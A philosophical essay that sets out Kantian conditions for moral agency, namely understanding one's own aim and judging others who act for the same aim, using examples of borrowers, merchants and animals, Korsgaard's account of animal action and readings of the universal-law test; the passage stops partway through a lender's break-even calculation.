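# Kantian conditions on moral agency: knowing one's own aim and judging others who act for the same aim

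## The two conditions and the parts of Kant's theory they rest on

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold to account for what it does. Most adults are moral agents, but newborns and sheep are not, and neither is a thunderstorm, although it can cause harm. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), a German philosopher who based morality on reason rather than on feeling, custom or the good effects of actions, gave one influential answer. On a Kantian view, a moral agent must meet two conditions: it must understand what it is acting for, and it must be able to assess others who act for the same thing.

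Suppose Maria borrows two hundred euros from a friend to pay her rent, which is due before her wages arrive. She meets the first condition if she knows that she is borrowing the money to pay the rent. Her colleague Tom also borrows money to pay his rent, but he promises to repay it while knowing that he never will. Maria meets the second condition if she can judge what Tom did and see that the same judgement would apply to her if she had done it. Neither condition requires her to be a good person. If Maria had made the lying promise herself, she would still be a moral agent, which is why her friend could blame her for it.

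Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains nearly all the material for the two conditions, but he never states them as a pair, and their wording is a modern summary. His closest phrase comes at 4:430 (the volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, which most translations print in the margin), where he writes that persons must be able to "contain in themselves the end of precisely the same action". There he means the person affected by the action, such as a lender who could not share the aim of a borrower who deceives him, rather than a second borrower acting for the same aim as the first. Recent writers do not necessarily use the two-part form either. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, list free will, a faculty of choice, autonomy, a sense of duty and the categorical imperative as what Kantian agency requires.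 These are parts of Kant's theory, and the two conditions describe what a being that had them could do.

### Agents, patients and things

Philosophers distinguish moral agents from moral patients, the beings whom others can treat rightly or wrongly. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Kant does not use these terms in the *Groundwork*. At 4:428 he divides beings into persons, who have reason and whom nobody may use merely as means, and things, which lack reason and have only relative worth. This division leaves little room for a patient that is not also an agent. A utilitarian, who asks first whether a being can suffer, would decide differently which beings are patients. The two conditions concern only agency, so a being that fails both might still have a claim to decent treatment, on grounds other than Kant's.

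### Acting on a principle

Agency requires action, which is more than behaviour. Kant writes at 4:412 that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to the *representation* of laws, that is, on principles. A loose tile slides off a roof according to the law of gravity, but when a roofer nails the tile down, his idea of that law explains why he does it. Kant calls this capacity the will, and also practical reason, because getting from a law to an action takes reasoning. Some human behaviour, such as a sneeze, is not action in this sense.

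The roofer acts so that nobody in the street gets hurt, and this is his end, or aim. An end belongs to an action as the agent conceives it, so the roofer has this end even if his nail splits the tile and brings it down. Kant defines an end as the ground on which a will determines itself to act (4:427), and he says that setting ends distinguishes rational nature from everything else (4:437).

A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant contrasts it with the practical law, the principle on which every rational being ought to act. He remarks at 4:421 that maxims often reflect a person's ignorance or inclinations, so a maxim can be foolish or wicked. Later readers usually put maxims in the standard form "in circumstances C, do A for end E". Maria's maxim would be "when the rent falls due before my wages arrive, borrow from a friend in order to pay on time". Kant's own examples are looser.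 His dishonest borrower at 4:422 resolves that whenever he believes himself short of money he will borrow and promise repayment, knowing he will never repay. This maxim includes C and A, but the reader has to infer E, escaping from distress, from the surrounding sentences. There are good grounds for including the end, as the standard form does, because Kant says at 4:436 that every maxim has a "matter", namely an end, as well as a form.

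### Two kinds of imperative, and two formulas

An imperative expresses an "ought". It applies only to a will that might fail to do what reason recommends, which is why Kant says at 4:414 that no imperatives hold for God.

Hypothetical imperatives bind only those who want a certain end. A doctor who wants to cure a patient and a poisoner who wants to kill him both need precise instructions, and Kant regards the two sets as equal in worth as instructions (4:415). Such imperatives bind because whoever really wills an end also wills, so far as reason decides the matter, the indispensable means within his power (4:417). But the poisoner can escape his instructions by giving up the murder. Advice about happiness is also hypothetical. Kant thinks that everyone wants to be happy, so nobody can escape this advice by giving up the aim, but people's idea of what would make them happy is so unsettled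 that reason can only counsel them, not command them (4:418).

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kant regarded his supreme moral principle as a categorical imperative, which all rational agents must follow despite any desires to the contrary, so that acting immorally is irrational. Hobbes, Locke and Aquinas had also tied moral requirements to rationality. Kant's view raises the questions of how a principle could bind people without appealing to any desire, and what such a principle would require them to do.

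At 4:420–421, Kant tries to derive the content of the categorical imperative from the bare idea of one. We don't know what a hypothetical imperative requires until we know its condition. A categorical imperative has no condition, so all that remains for a maxim to conform to is lawfulness as such, its fitness to hold for everyone. This gives Kant the formula of universal law: act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. His examples are meant to show that this principle can yield particular duties, though Hegel later complained that it has too little content to do so. In one example, at 4:423, a man whose life is going well decides to leave others to their troubles. Kant admits that humanity could survive if everyone lived by that maxim. But the man cannot will such a world, because he will sometimes need help himself and would have willed away his own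 hope of getting it.

The formula of humanity (4:429) focuses on the people whom an action affects. It requires one to treat humanity, in oneself and in anyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means rational nature, the capacity to set ends and find means to them. The first condition uses "end" for what an agent tries to bring about or otherwise acts for, such as paying the rent in Maria's case. Maria's friend, who already exists and so is not something to bring about, is an end in a different sense, one that Maria must never act against (4:437). Kant regards his formulas as versions of a single law (4:436), though some commentators think that the formula of humanity yields more definite duties than the formula of universal law does.

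### The merchant

Kant describes a merchant who charges every customer the same fixed price, so that a child buys as cheaply from him as anyone else (4:397). His customers get honest service, but it does not follow that he acts from honesty. He charges them fairly because he knows that a busy shop will lose trade if it overcharges the inexperienced, not because he has any special fondness for them. He acts *in conformity with* duty, because he does what duty requires, but he does not act *from* duty, which would mean doing it because duty requires it.

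In the standard form, the prudent merchant's maxim is "When an inexperienced customer comes in, I will charge the usual price in order to keep my trade." An honest merchant's maxim has the same circumstances and action, so an observer could not tell the two merchants apart by watching the sale. But his end is to deal fairly with the customer, and he adopts it because he recognises that he owes the customer fair dealing.

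The honest merchant acts from respect for the moral law. Kant defines duty at 4:400 as the necessity of an action from such respect, and in a note at 4:401 he responds to the suspicion that he is relying on a vague feeling. He grants that respect is a feeling but says that reason produces it, whereas inclination and fear come from outside influences. Respect is the awareness that a law binds one's will and outranks self-love.

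The first condition requires a moral agent to understand its own aim because the aim is part of the maxim. Without knowing what the merchant aims to achieve by charging a fixed price, neither he nor an observer can tell which maxim he is acting on. The passage at 4:399–400 looks awkward for this condition, since Kant says there that an action from duty gets its moral worth from its maxim and *not* from the aim it is supposed to attain. But his point is that success, or the attractiveness of the result, does not make an action good. Moral agency also doesn't depend on moral worth, since the prudent merchant is as much a moral agent as a neighbour who is honest from duty, even though Kant does not esteem his honesty.

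### Autonomy and heteronomy

For Kant, a will is autonomous when it is a law to itself, meaning that the principle that binds it comes from its own reason (4:440). Engineers use the word differently, for a system that runs without supervision. A will is heteronomous when the principle comes from something else, such as a desire or another's command. Someone who thinks "I ought not to lie if I want to keep my good name" bases the rule on her reputation, so it no longer applies once lying becomes safe. The rule does not depend on reputation if she thinks she ought not to lie even where no disgrace would follow (4:441).

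Kant believed that all earlier attempts to find the principle of morality had failed at this point (4:432–433). Earlier philosophers saw that duty binds people to laws but did not see that people could be subject to laws of their own making. They therefore needed some interest, such as a reward or a threat, to explain why anyone would obey, which made the command hypothetical.

A person who sometimes acts heteronomously is still an agent, because agency depends on having a will that could give itself the law. Kant claims at 4:454–455 that even the worst scoundrel becomes acquainted with the law's authority in breaking it. At 4:446 he uses "heteronomy" more widely, for natural causes in general, each of which is set to work by something else. Recent authors who call machines heteronomous, including Manna and Nath, and Fedotova (2023) in *The Problem of the Possibility of an Artificial Moral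 Agent*, rely on the idea that something or someone outside the machine determines what it does.

### Where each condition enters

The first condition, that agents know their own aim, comes from Kant's account of maxims. To act is to act on a principle, every maxim contains an end, and a will determines itself by the end it has in view (4:427, 4:436). A being with no grasp of what it was acting for would therefore have no maxim to test. The second condition, that agents can judge others who act for the same aim, comes from the test itself. A maxim has to hold "for myself as well as for others" (4:403), and rational beings must consider their maxims from their own point of view and from that of every other rational being (4:438). Anyone who does the same action in the same circumstances for the same end acts on the same maxim. If Maria finds that she could not will Tom's maxim as a law, she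 has judged Tom and every other borrower like him, herself included. Kant's question at 4:426 is whether all rational beings must judge *their own* actions by maxims they could will as laws, so the extension to Tom is an inference, but it looks safe. According to 4:424, people who do wrong want the opposite of their maxim to remain the general law while they make an exception for themselves. If Maria could apply the test only to other people, or only to herself, she would not be testing whether the maxim could hold for everyone. To judge Tom, she does need to know what his maxim was, which is harder than knowing what he did.

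### Rational beings, human or not

Kant deliberately leaves the human species out of this. At 4:389 he says that the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not only humans. At 4:412 he wants to derive moral laws from the concept of a rational being in general, and at 4:425 he warns against deriving them from any peculiarity of human nature. He argues that a law that depended on human feelings or propensities would hold only for creatures that had them, and so would lack the necessity that a moral law needs.

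Manna and Nath describe Kantian ethics as anthropocentric, or centered on human beings. This description fits Kant's examples, which are all about people, better than it fits his argument. Manna and Nath acknowledge in their notes that Kant never ruled out non-human agency and that any being with enough rational competence could have it. They also quote a passage from his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that extends the moral law to all finite beings with reason and will, and to God.

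Animals fall outside Kant's standard for moral agency because of what he believed they can and can't do. Manna and Nath trace this belief to his *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he says that sensible impulses can necessitate an animal's choice, while a human being feels the same impulses but can determine himself independently of them. If some animal could step back from its impulses and act on a principle, Kant's standard would have to include it.

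## Understanding the aim of one's own action

Deciding whether a dog, a machine or a person meets the first condition requires knowing what "understanding one's aim" involves. The phrase could refer to at least four abilities. A being may behave as if it had a goal. It may represent the goal, meaning that some inner state stands for the goal and steers its behaviour. It may know that the goal is its own. Or it may be able to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. These abilities build on one another, roughly in that order, and a being can have the simpler ones without the rest.

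### Four senses and five cases

A thermostat set to twenty degrees switches the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. An observer could predict its behaviour by pretending that it wants the room at twenty degrees. Biologists often describe organisms in the same way, and Okasha, a philosopher of biology, traces one debate about such descriptions to the mid-twentieth century, when biologists and philosophers tried to work out what the apparent goal-directedness of living things consists of. The thermostat's apparent goal-directedness is minimal. Its setting, which someone might call a representation of the goal, only fixes the temperature at which a switch closes, and the thermostat will not turn on an electric heater instead if the boiler breaks down.

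It is harder to tell whether a hunting spider represents its goal. Suppose it leaps on small things that move, and keeps leaping just as readily on a paper pellet that someone drags past on a thread. A link between a kind of movement and a kind of leap would then explain everything it does. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes the standard distinction, on which associations explain response behaviour, whereas a genuinely purposive action normally happens only when it fulfils the agent's purpose. But suppose the spider takes a roundabout path, loses sight of the fly on the way and still comes out just above it. Something in the spider must have stood in for the fly while it was out of sight, and that would be evidence that the spider represents its goal.

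A dog that wants a walk may fetch its lead, drop it at its owner's feet and, if that fails, scratch at the door. It tries different means to the same result, so it very probably represents that result. It is less clear whether the dog knows that it wants a walk. It may just find the walk attractive, without thinking about itself.

A sleepwalker goes downstairs, steps around a chair and unlocks the front door. He moves around the house too well for his movements to be mere twitches, yet he doesn't know that he is leaving, and in the morning he can't say why the door was open. Awake, he could have asked himself whether going out at three in the morning was a good idea. He still has that ability while he sleeps, but he can't use it. So his family doesn't blame him for the open door, although they would if he had left it open while awake.

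The last case is a clerk who rejects every housing application that lacks a second signature, because his supervisor told him to. He may not know whether the rule is meant to prevent fraud, say, or to keep certain people out. But the first condition requires him to know his own aim in following the rule, not the supervisor's aim in making it. He does know his own aim, which might be to keep his job. Kant held that others can force a person to do things but cannot make him adopt an aim, so the clerk can't claim that his supervisor gave him this one. He can ask whether keeping his job is worth what he does to the applicants, even if he never has.

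| | Behaves as if it had a goal | Represents the goal | Knows that the goal is its own | Can ask whether the goal is worth pursuing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | yes | no | no | no |
| Hunting spider | yes | perhaps | no evidence | no evidence |
| Dog | yes | very probably | unclear | no good evidence |
| Sleepwalker | yes | apparently | not while asleep | not while asleep |
| Clerk | yes | yes | yes | yes, even if he never does |

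### Korsgaard on animal and human action

In *Fellow Creatures*, Christine Korsgaard (2004) gives a Kantian account in which animals act for purposes. She starts with Kant's idea that every action combines an incentive with a principle. The incentive is a representation that makes it occur to the agent to act, by presenting something as attractive or aversive in a particular way, for instance as edible or dangerous. The principle determines how the agent responds. If a cat's principle is to chase small scurrying creatures, a mouse's movements give it an incentive to chase. If a person's principle is to help those in need, someone else's need gives them an incentive to help.

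Korsgaard holds that an animal's principles are its instincts, and that acting on instinct involves more than a representation triggering a movement. The smell of a baking pie can make a man's mouth water, and it can also bring him to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action, because he takes his interest in the pie as a reason to go. She thinks animals have a primitive version of this, an automatic sense that a certain response is appropriate, though she admits it is difficult to say exactly what that sense consists in. Instincts, as she uses the word, can also be learned, as when a puppy that has met a porcupine and a beehive comes to see both as things to avoid. She calls this ability to learn new responses intelligence, and she thinks people often confuse it with reason.

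In *Interacting with Animals*, Korsgaard (2011) accepts that animals have some awareness of themselves and treats self-consciousness as a matter of degree. A tiger that stands downwind of her prey is locating herself in relation to it in physical space, and an animal that makes a gesture of submission when a dominant one arrives is locating himself in a social order. Apes, dolphins and elephants have passed the mirror test, in which a scientist paints a spot on an animal's body and watches whether it reaches for the spot on itself when it sees its reflection. Passing may show that the animal is aware of itself as the subject of its experiences, but it does not show that the animal is aware of its own desires and fears. These may shape how it sees the world, so that it sees food as appetising without ever noticing that it is hungry. Korsgaard allows for exceptions, since Koko, a gorilla, and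 Alex, a grey parrot, both learned to express something like "I want".

Human beings know what they want and fear, and they know that these attitudes influence what they do. When an animal runs from something frightening, its fear is the ground of its running. Korsgaard says one could call the fear the animal's reason, although the animal does not know this. A person who feels the same fear can notice that it is prompting her to run. That gives her what Korsgaard calls reflective distance from the impulse, and she can ask whether to let it move her. In the 2004 lecture, Korsgaard expresses this thought as "I am inclined to do act-A for the sake of end-E", followed by the question whether one should. The statement is very close to the standard form of a maxim, and Kant would answer the question with his formula of universal law.

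Maria's colleague Tom took out a loan to pay his own rent and lied about repaying it. His empty account makes a lie look useful to him. As a human, he can notice that his need makes the lie attractive, and he can ask whether needing money is a good enough reason to promise what he won't do. If he answers honestly and acts on the answer, he is governing himself by a principle. If he never asks, or asks and lies anyway, he is still a being that could have responded differently to his need, which a hungry cat apparently is not. According to Kohler (2021), Korsgaard holds that the purpose of all agency, animal or human, is self-constitution, which is roughly the agent maintaining itself, and that only a rational being has access to this purpose.

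Korsgaard developed the account partly in a dispute with the primatologist Frans de Waal, replying to him in his book *Primates and Philosophers* (2006). De Waal finds the beginnings of morality in the empathy of apes and other social animals. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) objects that biologists who look for morality in altruistic behaviour miss what she calls normative self-government, the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. Mihailov reports that she calls such explanations "content based" because they define morality by outcomes such as sharing and reconciliation. A chimpanzee and a nurse may both comfort someone in distress, but the nurse can also do it when she feels no sympathy, because she thinks she should. Korsgaard speculates that this capacity may have begun when our ancestors turned the instincts of dominance inwards and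 each individual came to dominate itself. In *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace Comments on Fellow Creatures*, she denies that it makes people better than animals, saying that the claim of human superiority makes no sense.

### Knowing a desire and judging it

Korsgaard goes quickly from being aware of what motivates us to being able to judge it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. It notes that in a broad sense an agent is anything that senses its environment and responds, including a thermostat, and then distinguishes three more demanding levels of agency. An intentional agent sets and pursues goals using beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also form attitudes towards its own beliefs and desires, and so endorse or reject them. A rational agent can, in addition, consider whether its attitudes and actions are justified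 and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

This scale is meant to help decide which AI systems might be moral patients, and Long and colleagues think there is a realistic possibility that some systems will reach these levels by about 2035. They say much less about moral agency, but their remarks agree with Kant. They note that many philosophers think only a being that can reason about its actions can be accountable for them. On this view, a killing by a hurricane is bad, but a killing by a rational agent is also wrong. They leave open whether an unconscious system could have beliefs and desires. Some hold that states that function as beliefs and desires are enough, and others that there must be something it feels like to have them. This disagreement already affects the first condition when we ask whether a being represents its goal, because a state that merely steers behaviour might not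 count as the being's own view of anything.

Their rational agency matches the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, but their reflective agency does not exactly match any of the four senses. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes not only knows that he has this desire but also wants to be rid of it. His wish may come only from a dislike of coughing, though, in which case one desire conflicts with another and he hasn't asked whether he has good reason to smoke. If this is possible, a being could know its desires, and even have desires about them, without being able to judge them.

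Korsgaard could draw a reply from her view that an animal already has a rough sense that its response is appropriate. If it became aware of its own impulses, it would presumably become aware of that sense too, and would then naturally wonder whether the response really was appropriate. This is plausible for creatures like us, but it doesn't show that the two abilities must always go together. Koko and Alex are reasons for caution, since an animal can express what it wants without showing that it can ask whether it should want it. Long and colleagues suggest that many animals have all three levels of agency in a limited form, including some ability to represent their own mental states, but apparently lack the kind of thought that can be true or false and stand in logical relations. So the boundary may be less sharp than Korsgaard's contrast between instinct and reason makes it look.

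### The argument that animals are not moral agents

Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, draws the following argument out of Korsgaard's work:

1. Rationality is both a necessary and a sufficient condition for being able to act morally.
2. Non-human animals lack rationality.
3. So non-human animals cannot act morally.

A being can be capable of acting morally without behaving well. Korsgaard supports the first premise with her account of self-government. To act on a principle because it ought to, a being must be able to assess its principles, so rationality is necessary for moral agency. Rationality is also sufficient, because a being that is conscious of its principles can hardly avoid assessing them. The second premise rests on the claim that an animal's attitudes are invisible to it. Korsgaard believes this but does not regard it as true by definition. She says in a note that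 only observation can settle which creatures are rational, and that some other species on this planet may be.

A defender of animals could reject the first premise. The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that an animal can be moral if emotions such as concern for others function as its reasons. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, an exchange with the philosopher Tom Sorell, he agrees that moral behaviour requires acting for certain kinds of reason, but maintains that some animals do so. If a dog goes to a crying child out of concern, the child's distress is its reason. Korsgaard could accept this, since she allows that fear is the fleeing animal's reason, but still insist that the dog doesn't know its reason as a reason. Fitzpatrick argues in *Animal Morality* that such disputes come down largely to different definitions of morality, which seems right here. Rowlands calls such animals moral subjects but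 does not claim that they are responsible for what they do. The first condition is about beings that others can hold to account, and a dog may be kind without being accountable in this way.

Nelson instead objects that "rationality" changes its meaning between the premises. The objection relies on Kant's view that people can regard themselves from two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, the one scientists take, prior causes fully determine everything a person does, including her reasoning. From the practical standpoint, the one she takes when deciding what to do, she has to regard herself as free. Kant ties moral responsibility to freedom, so no observable trait can prove that a being is responsible. If "rationality" in the first premise means the free reason that a deliberating person ascribes to herself, Kant would accept the premise. But the second premise is about what animals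 can and can't do, and nobody can observe that an animal lacks free reason, so there the word has to mean a psychological ability. If it means a psychological ability in both premises, Nelson says, Kant would reject the first, because such an ability does not suffice for freedom.

Some readers of Kant think he was describing two worlds, one of appearances and one of things in themselves, and not just two standpoints. According to Nelson, the argument still fails on this reading. Kant thinks we can know nothing specific about things in themselves, so we could not tell whether what lies behind a human mind is the same sort of thing as what lies behind a crow's.

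Part of this objection fails because Korsgaard's conclusion about animals requires only that rationality be necessary for morality, so she could drop the claim that it is also sufficient. The rest of the objection is that, for Kant, the absence of an observable ability can't rule out freedom. That is correct as a reading of his metaphysics, but it applies to everything. Nelson takes an example from the Kant scholar Patrick Frierson, in which a sapling outgrows and destroys the tree it came from. On Kant's principles, nobody can strictly prove that the sapling is not a free being guilty of killing its parent. Frierson and Nelson respond by looking for empirical markers, observable abilities that give some reason to think a being morally responsible without proving it, and the sapling has none. Read this way, the argument about animals is inductive, like our best arguments that other people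 are agents, and its strength depends on the evidence for its second premise.

Kant denied that animals have concepts, but the evidence has moved somewhat against him. Nelson discusses experiments by Smirnova and colleagues (2021) on crows and Amazon parrots. The birds first learned to match a sample card to another card with the same colour, shape or number of items. Kant could explain this without concepts, as an inclination that training attaches to certain features. Then, with no further training, the birds had to match cards by a relation. If the sample showed a cross and a square, the right choice was a card with a circle and a triangle rather than one with two triangles, because the sample also had two different shapes. The birds did almost as well as before. Since the matching cards shared no colour or shape, Nelson concludes that the birds grasped sameness and difference as such,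 which requires concepts by Kant's standards.

This undermines Kant's reason for excluding animals more than it undermines his conclusion. A crow can recognize that two pairs of items on cards are alike in being different without comparing its own aims with anything. Many researchers now accept that primates and some other animals have metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. Nelson similarly points out that the abilities tested in these studies do not include evaluating one's reasons. For the further markers, such as the ability to bind oneself to a principle, Nelson finds only suggestive evidence. So if "rational" means able to question one's aims, the second premise still looks more likely than not for most animals, though an experiment could overturn it.

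### Hidden motives

People may not meet Kant's standard either, if understanding one's aim means knowing for certain what moves one. At 4:407 in the *Groundwork*, Kant says that experience can never establish with complete certainty that someone did a dutiful action purely from duty. Even after the most searching self-examination, we can't rule out that a secret impulse of self-love was the real cause, and we like to flatter ourselves with a nobler motive. The merchant in Kant's example may believe that he charges a fixed price because he owes his customers fair dealing, when in fact he is protecting his trade. He would then be mistaken about his own maxim. Nelson uses the passage to argue against identifying rational beings by what they know about their maxims, and adds that later psychological work, such as Nisbett and Wilson (1977), seems to support Kant's doubts.

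The merchant still knows that he is selling sugar, that he means to charge the usual price and that he wants the child to leave with the right change. Kant's doubt is about the motives behind these aims, in particular whether duty would have been enough without self-interest. Maria may likewise overlook some of her motives for borrowing from this friend rather than another, but she is hardly mistaken that she wants to pay the rent.

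Even when the merchant is mistaken about his aim, he acts under a conception of it. When he notices he has given the child too little change, he calls her back, because short change does not fit the aim he takes himself to have. If a friend suggests that he is honest only for the sake of business, he can consider the charge, deny it or be ashamed. To be wrong about his aim in this way, he must have an idea of it, which a thermostat lacks. The first condition therefore requires an agent to act under a conception of its aim, but that conception can be incomplete and partly false.

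There is a limit to how false a person's conception of their own aim can be. If the merchant would have done the same whatever he believed about his aim, and only made up an account of it when asked, his conception would have played no part in the action. Perhaps this happens fairly often, and researchers who ask language models to report on their own behaviour have to worry about the same thing. If it always happened, people would not be agents in Kant's sense. But everyday planning would then be hard to explain. For example, if Maria's wages had arrived a day early, she would have seen that she no longer needed the loan and not asked for it.

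In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant makes self-knowledge a duty rather than drawing a sceptical conclusion from its difficulty (6:441). The first command among a person's duties to himself is to know his own heart and to examine whether the sources of his actions are pure or impure, even though its depths are hard to fathom. This command would be pointless if self-knowledge came automatically, and unfair if no one could make any progress with it. Since only moral agents have duties, a merchant who has never looked into his motives must already be an agent to have neglected this duty to himself. He could start by asking whether he would keep his prices fixed if his customers had no other shop to go to.

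### What the first condition requires

Behaving as if one had a goal is not enough to meet the first condition, because a thermostat does that and has no maxim. Representing a goal is not enough either. The represented goal may guide a spider to the fly without the spider having any view of itself as hunting, and then there is nothing it could reconsider. A being that knows the goal is its own comes much nearer, because it could in principle state its maxim in the form "I am doing this for that." But if it could go no further, it would know its aims the way a man knows his height, as a fact he can report but not change by thinking about it. It might predict its own behaviour very well, but blaming it would make no sense, since it could only watch its aims take effect.

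The condition therefore requires the ability to ask whether one's aim is worth pursuing, and to act on the answer. This fits Kant's definition of an end as the ground on which a will determines *itself*, which implies that the agent could have declined the end. The condition does not require anyone to use the ability each time. People buy bread and answer letters without examining their purposes, and the clerk may never examine his in his whole career, but they are all accountable because they could have done so. The sleepwalker has the ability but cannot use it while asleep, which excuses what he does then, though he remains the same kind of being. Infants are harder to classify. Korsgaard counts them as rational beings whose reason has not yet developed, but she is discussing how others may treat them, and nobody thinks that infants are to blame for anything.

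The first condition does not include the second, although both involve assessment, because a person can question her aims by a standard that concerns nobody else. Before Maria borrows the money, she may ask only whether the debt will make her miserable next month. She has then asked whether her aim is worth pursuing given that risk, but she has not yet formed any view about Tom and his loan.

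## Judging others who act for the same aim

Maria can assess Tom's lying promise in at least three ways. She can check whether she would excuse herself for doing what she condemns in him. She can ask whether a lying promise would still get Tom the rent money if everyone short of money made one. And she can ask whether Tom could justify his lie to the friend who lent him the money. Someone might be able to do one of these but not another, so it matters which of them the second condition requires.

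### Treating like cases alike

Tom fits Kant's description at 4:424 of the wrongdoer who makes an exception for himself. His lie works because his friend trusts promises, and his friend trusts them because most people keep theirs. If a flatmate later borrows from Tom and never repays him, and Tom is outraged, he is condemning the maxim he himself acted on.

Since the same maxim calls for the same verdict, Maria could excuse a lie of her own only if her case differed from Tom's. Suppose a thief emptied her account, while Tom lost his wages betting on horses. She can appeal to that difference as long as she would accept the same excuse from any other borrower who had been robbed, including Tom if it happened to him next year, but she can't excuse the lie just because it is hers.

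A person can be consistent in this way and still have bad principles. Suppose Tom doesn't object when people lie to him. He thinks that anyone short of money may deceive a lender, and that lenders should look after themselves. He makes no exception for himself, so Maria cannot accuse him of inconsistency. To criticise him, she needs a standard for judging the principle itself.

### Wanting the same thing

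It doesn't help that she and Tom have the same aim. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:28), Kant recalls a pledge that people attributed to King Francis I of France, who fought the Emperor Charles V for control of Milan: what my brother Charles wants, I want too. Both wanted Milan, but each wanted it for himself, so their agreement about what was worth having caused the war.

Kant uses the story to argue against people who think that the pursuit of happiness could serve as a universal law because everybody wants to be happy. Each person wants his own happiness. These wants may happen to fit together, but nothing guarantees it, and a law has to hold whether or not they do.

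"The same aim" in the second condition must therefore mean the same kind of aim. Tom needs money for his rent and Maria needs money for hers, so they are rivals if their friend has only two hundred euros to lend. Maria can still assess Tom, because she can put herself in the position of someone who needs rent money and consider his way of getting it. Francis could have assessed Charles the same way, by asking what would happen to Milan if everyone who wanted a city sent an army to take it.

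### Three accounts of the contradiction

The false promise at 4:422 is Kant's own example of how to answer such questions. In the standard form, Tom's maxim has these parts:

- Circumstances: when I believe that I am short of money,
- Action: I will borrow some and promise to repay it, knowing that I never will,
- End: in order to get the money I need.

Kant suggests treating a maxim as if one's will could turn it into a law of nature. So Maria imagines a world in which, by a law of nature, everyone who is short of money makes a lying promise. Nobody in that world would believe such promises, and people would laugh at them. Kant concludes that the maxim "would make the promise itself and the end to be accomplished by it impossible". His readers disagree about which of these two impossibilities, that of promising or that of getting the money, is the contradiction he was looking for.

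Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three answers. On the logical reading, nobody can coherently conceive of the world the maxim describes. Everyone in need would make lying promises to repay, yet nobody would, because you can't make such a promise to people who have stopped accepting them. On the teleological reading, the purpose of promising is to create trust, and the contradiction is that promising would no longer be fit for that purpose. Korsgaard defends the practical reading, on which Tom defeats his own purpose because he intends to get money by making a false promise while willing a world in which false promises get nobody any money.

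The three readings give the same result for Tom but different results for violence. Korsgaard takes an example from the philosopher Paul Dietrichson, in which a mother resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth. Korsgaard objects that this is not yet a proper maxim, because a baby's weight is not recognisable as a reason for killing it. She substitutes a mother who kills babies that cry more than average at night, in order to get enough sleep. A world where every such mother did this would be horrible, but we can easily conceive of it. Promising is a practice that exists only while people mostly follow its rules, whereas killing depends only on the laws of nature, so no amount of killing will make it impossible. On the logical reading, there is therefore no contradiction.

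Dietrichson proposes using Kant's other test, which rules out maxims whose universal adoption we can conceive but cannot will. Kant uses that test for duties such as helping others, where people have some freedom about how much to do. Korsgaard replies that people have no such freedom about killing children, so the test would produce the wrong kind of duty.

The teleological reading looks better here, since instincts might have natural purposes even where no practice exists. Kant argues this way about suicide at 4:422. When a man kills himself out of self-love, he destroys life because of a feeling whose function is to preserve it. But as Korsgaard points out, the man doesn't intend to rely on that instinct, and he may not care whether it works. He can wish away both the instinct and its purpose. H. J. Paton, the main defender of the teleological reading, appeals to a harmony among all human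 purposes rather than to nature's purposes, so he has to assume that this harmony needs promises before he can condemn false ones.

On the practical reading, the only purpose that matters is the one in the maxim. Korsgaard bases her main argument for this reading on Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives at 4:417. Someone who wills an end, and doesn't just wish for it, sees himself as the one who will bring it about, and therefore wills some available means. Tom relies on the instruction "if you want ready money, make a false promise", which works only while lenders believe promises. If he also wills that everyone in need should follow it, he wills a situation in which a false promise would not get him the money. He contradicts himself in the same sense as a patient who wants to be cured and, for no reason, refuses the only medicine.

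This argument uses no moral ideas, which is important to Korsgaard. Kant wants to eventually show that immoral conduct is irrational, and his argument would be circular if his test already assumed that rational people care about morality.

Hegel objected that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. He was discussing another of Kant's examples, a man who keeps money that someone left with him for safekeeping, but the objection would apply to promises too. Korsgaard grants that such a world is possible, though Barbara Herman, another Kantian, suggested to her that a society with nothing like promises might be as hard to imagine as one with nothing like property. Tom still cannot appeal to that possibility, because he is about to make a promise and wants the practice to exist so that he can use it. F. H. Bradley, a British follower of Hegel, complained that the test would also condemn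 charity, since if everyone helped the poor there would be no poor left to help. The practical reading avoids this problem because someone who gives to the poor wants to relieve their need, and if the need disappears she has what she wanted.

The practical reading also fits the wording of the second condition best. Maria has to imagine the people who share Tom's circumstances and his aim. She assesses him by asking how useful his method would be to him if everyone who acts for that aim adopted it.

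Korsgaard's reading also rules out some violence. She considers a candidate who plans to murder a rival for a job. If this were the standard way of getting jobs, he would be the next victim and couldn't keep the job. More generally, to want something is to want to be secure in having it. The same argument would apply to Francis, who presumably wanted to keep Milan and not just to enter it. But someone who kills for revenge wants only his enemy's death, and he would still achieve it if all vengeful people did the same. Korsgaard admits that her reading can't easily be used to condemn this killer, or the suicide, and she thinks that the formula of humanity deals with revenge much better.

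Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, also challenges Korsgaard's reading on textual grounds, arguing that the logical reading is more faithful to what Kant wrote and that she rejects the teleological one because she misunderstands what teleology does for him. Korsgaard had already conceded part of this, saying that Kant's language supports all three readings and that he may not have noticed that they differ. If so, her case has to rest on which test works best, and hers works best where one person takes advantage of others who want the same thing, which is the situation the second condition describes.

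### A lender's arithmetic

A calculation with invented numbers helps show how Tom's method fails. A lender gives each borrower 100 euros in return for a promise to repay 110. Some share *d* of the borrowers will repay nothing, and she can't tell in advance who they are. She has no other costs, so her expected return on each loan is 110 × (1 − *d*). She breaks even when this equals 100, so she should expect to lose money if *d* is more than 1 − 100/110, or about 9.1%.

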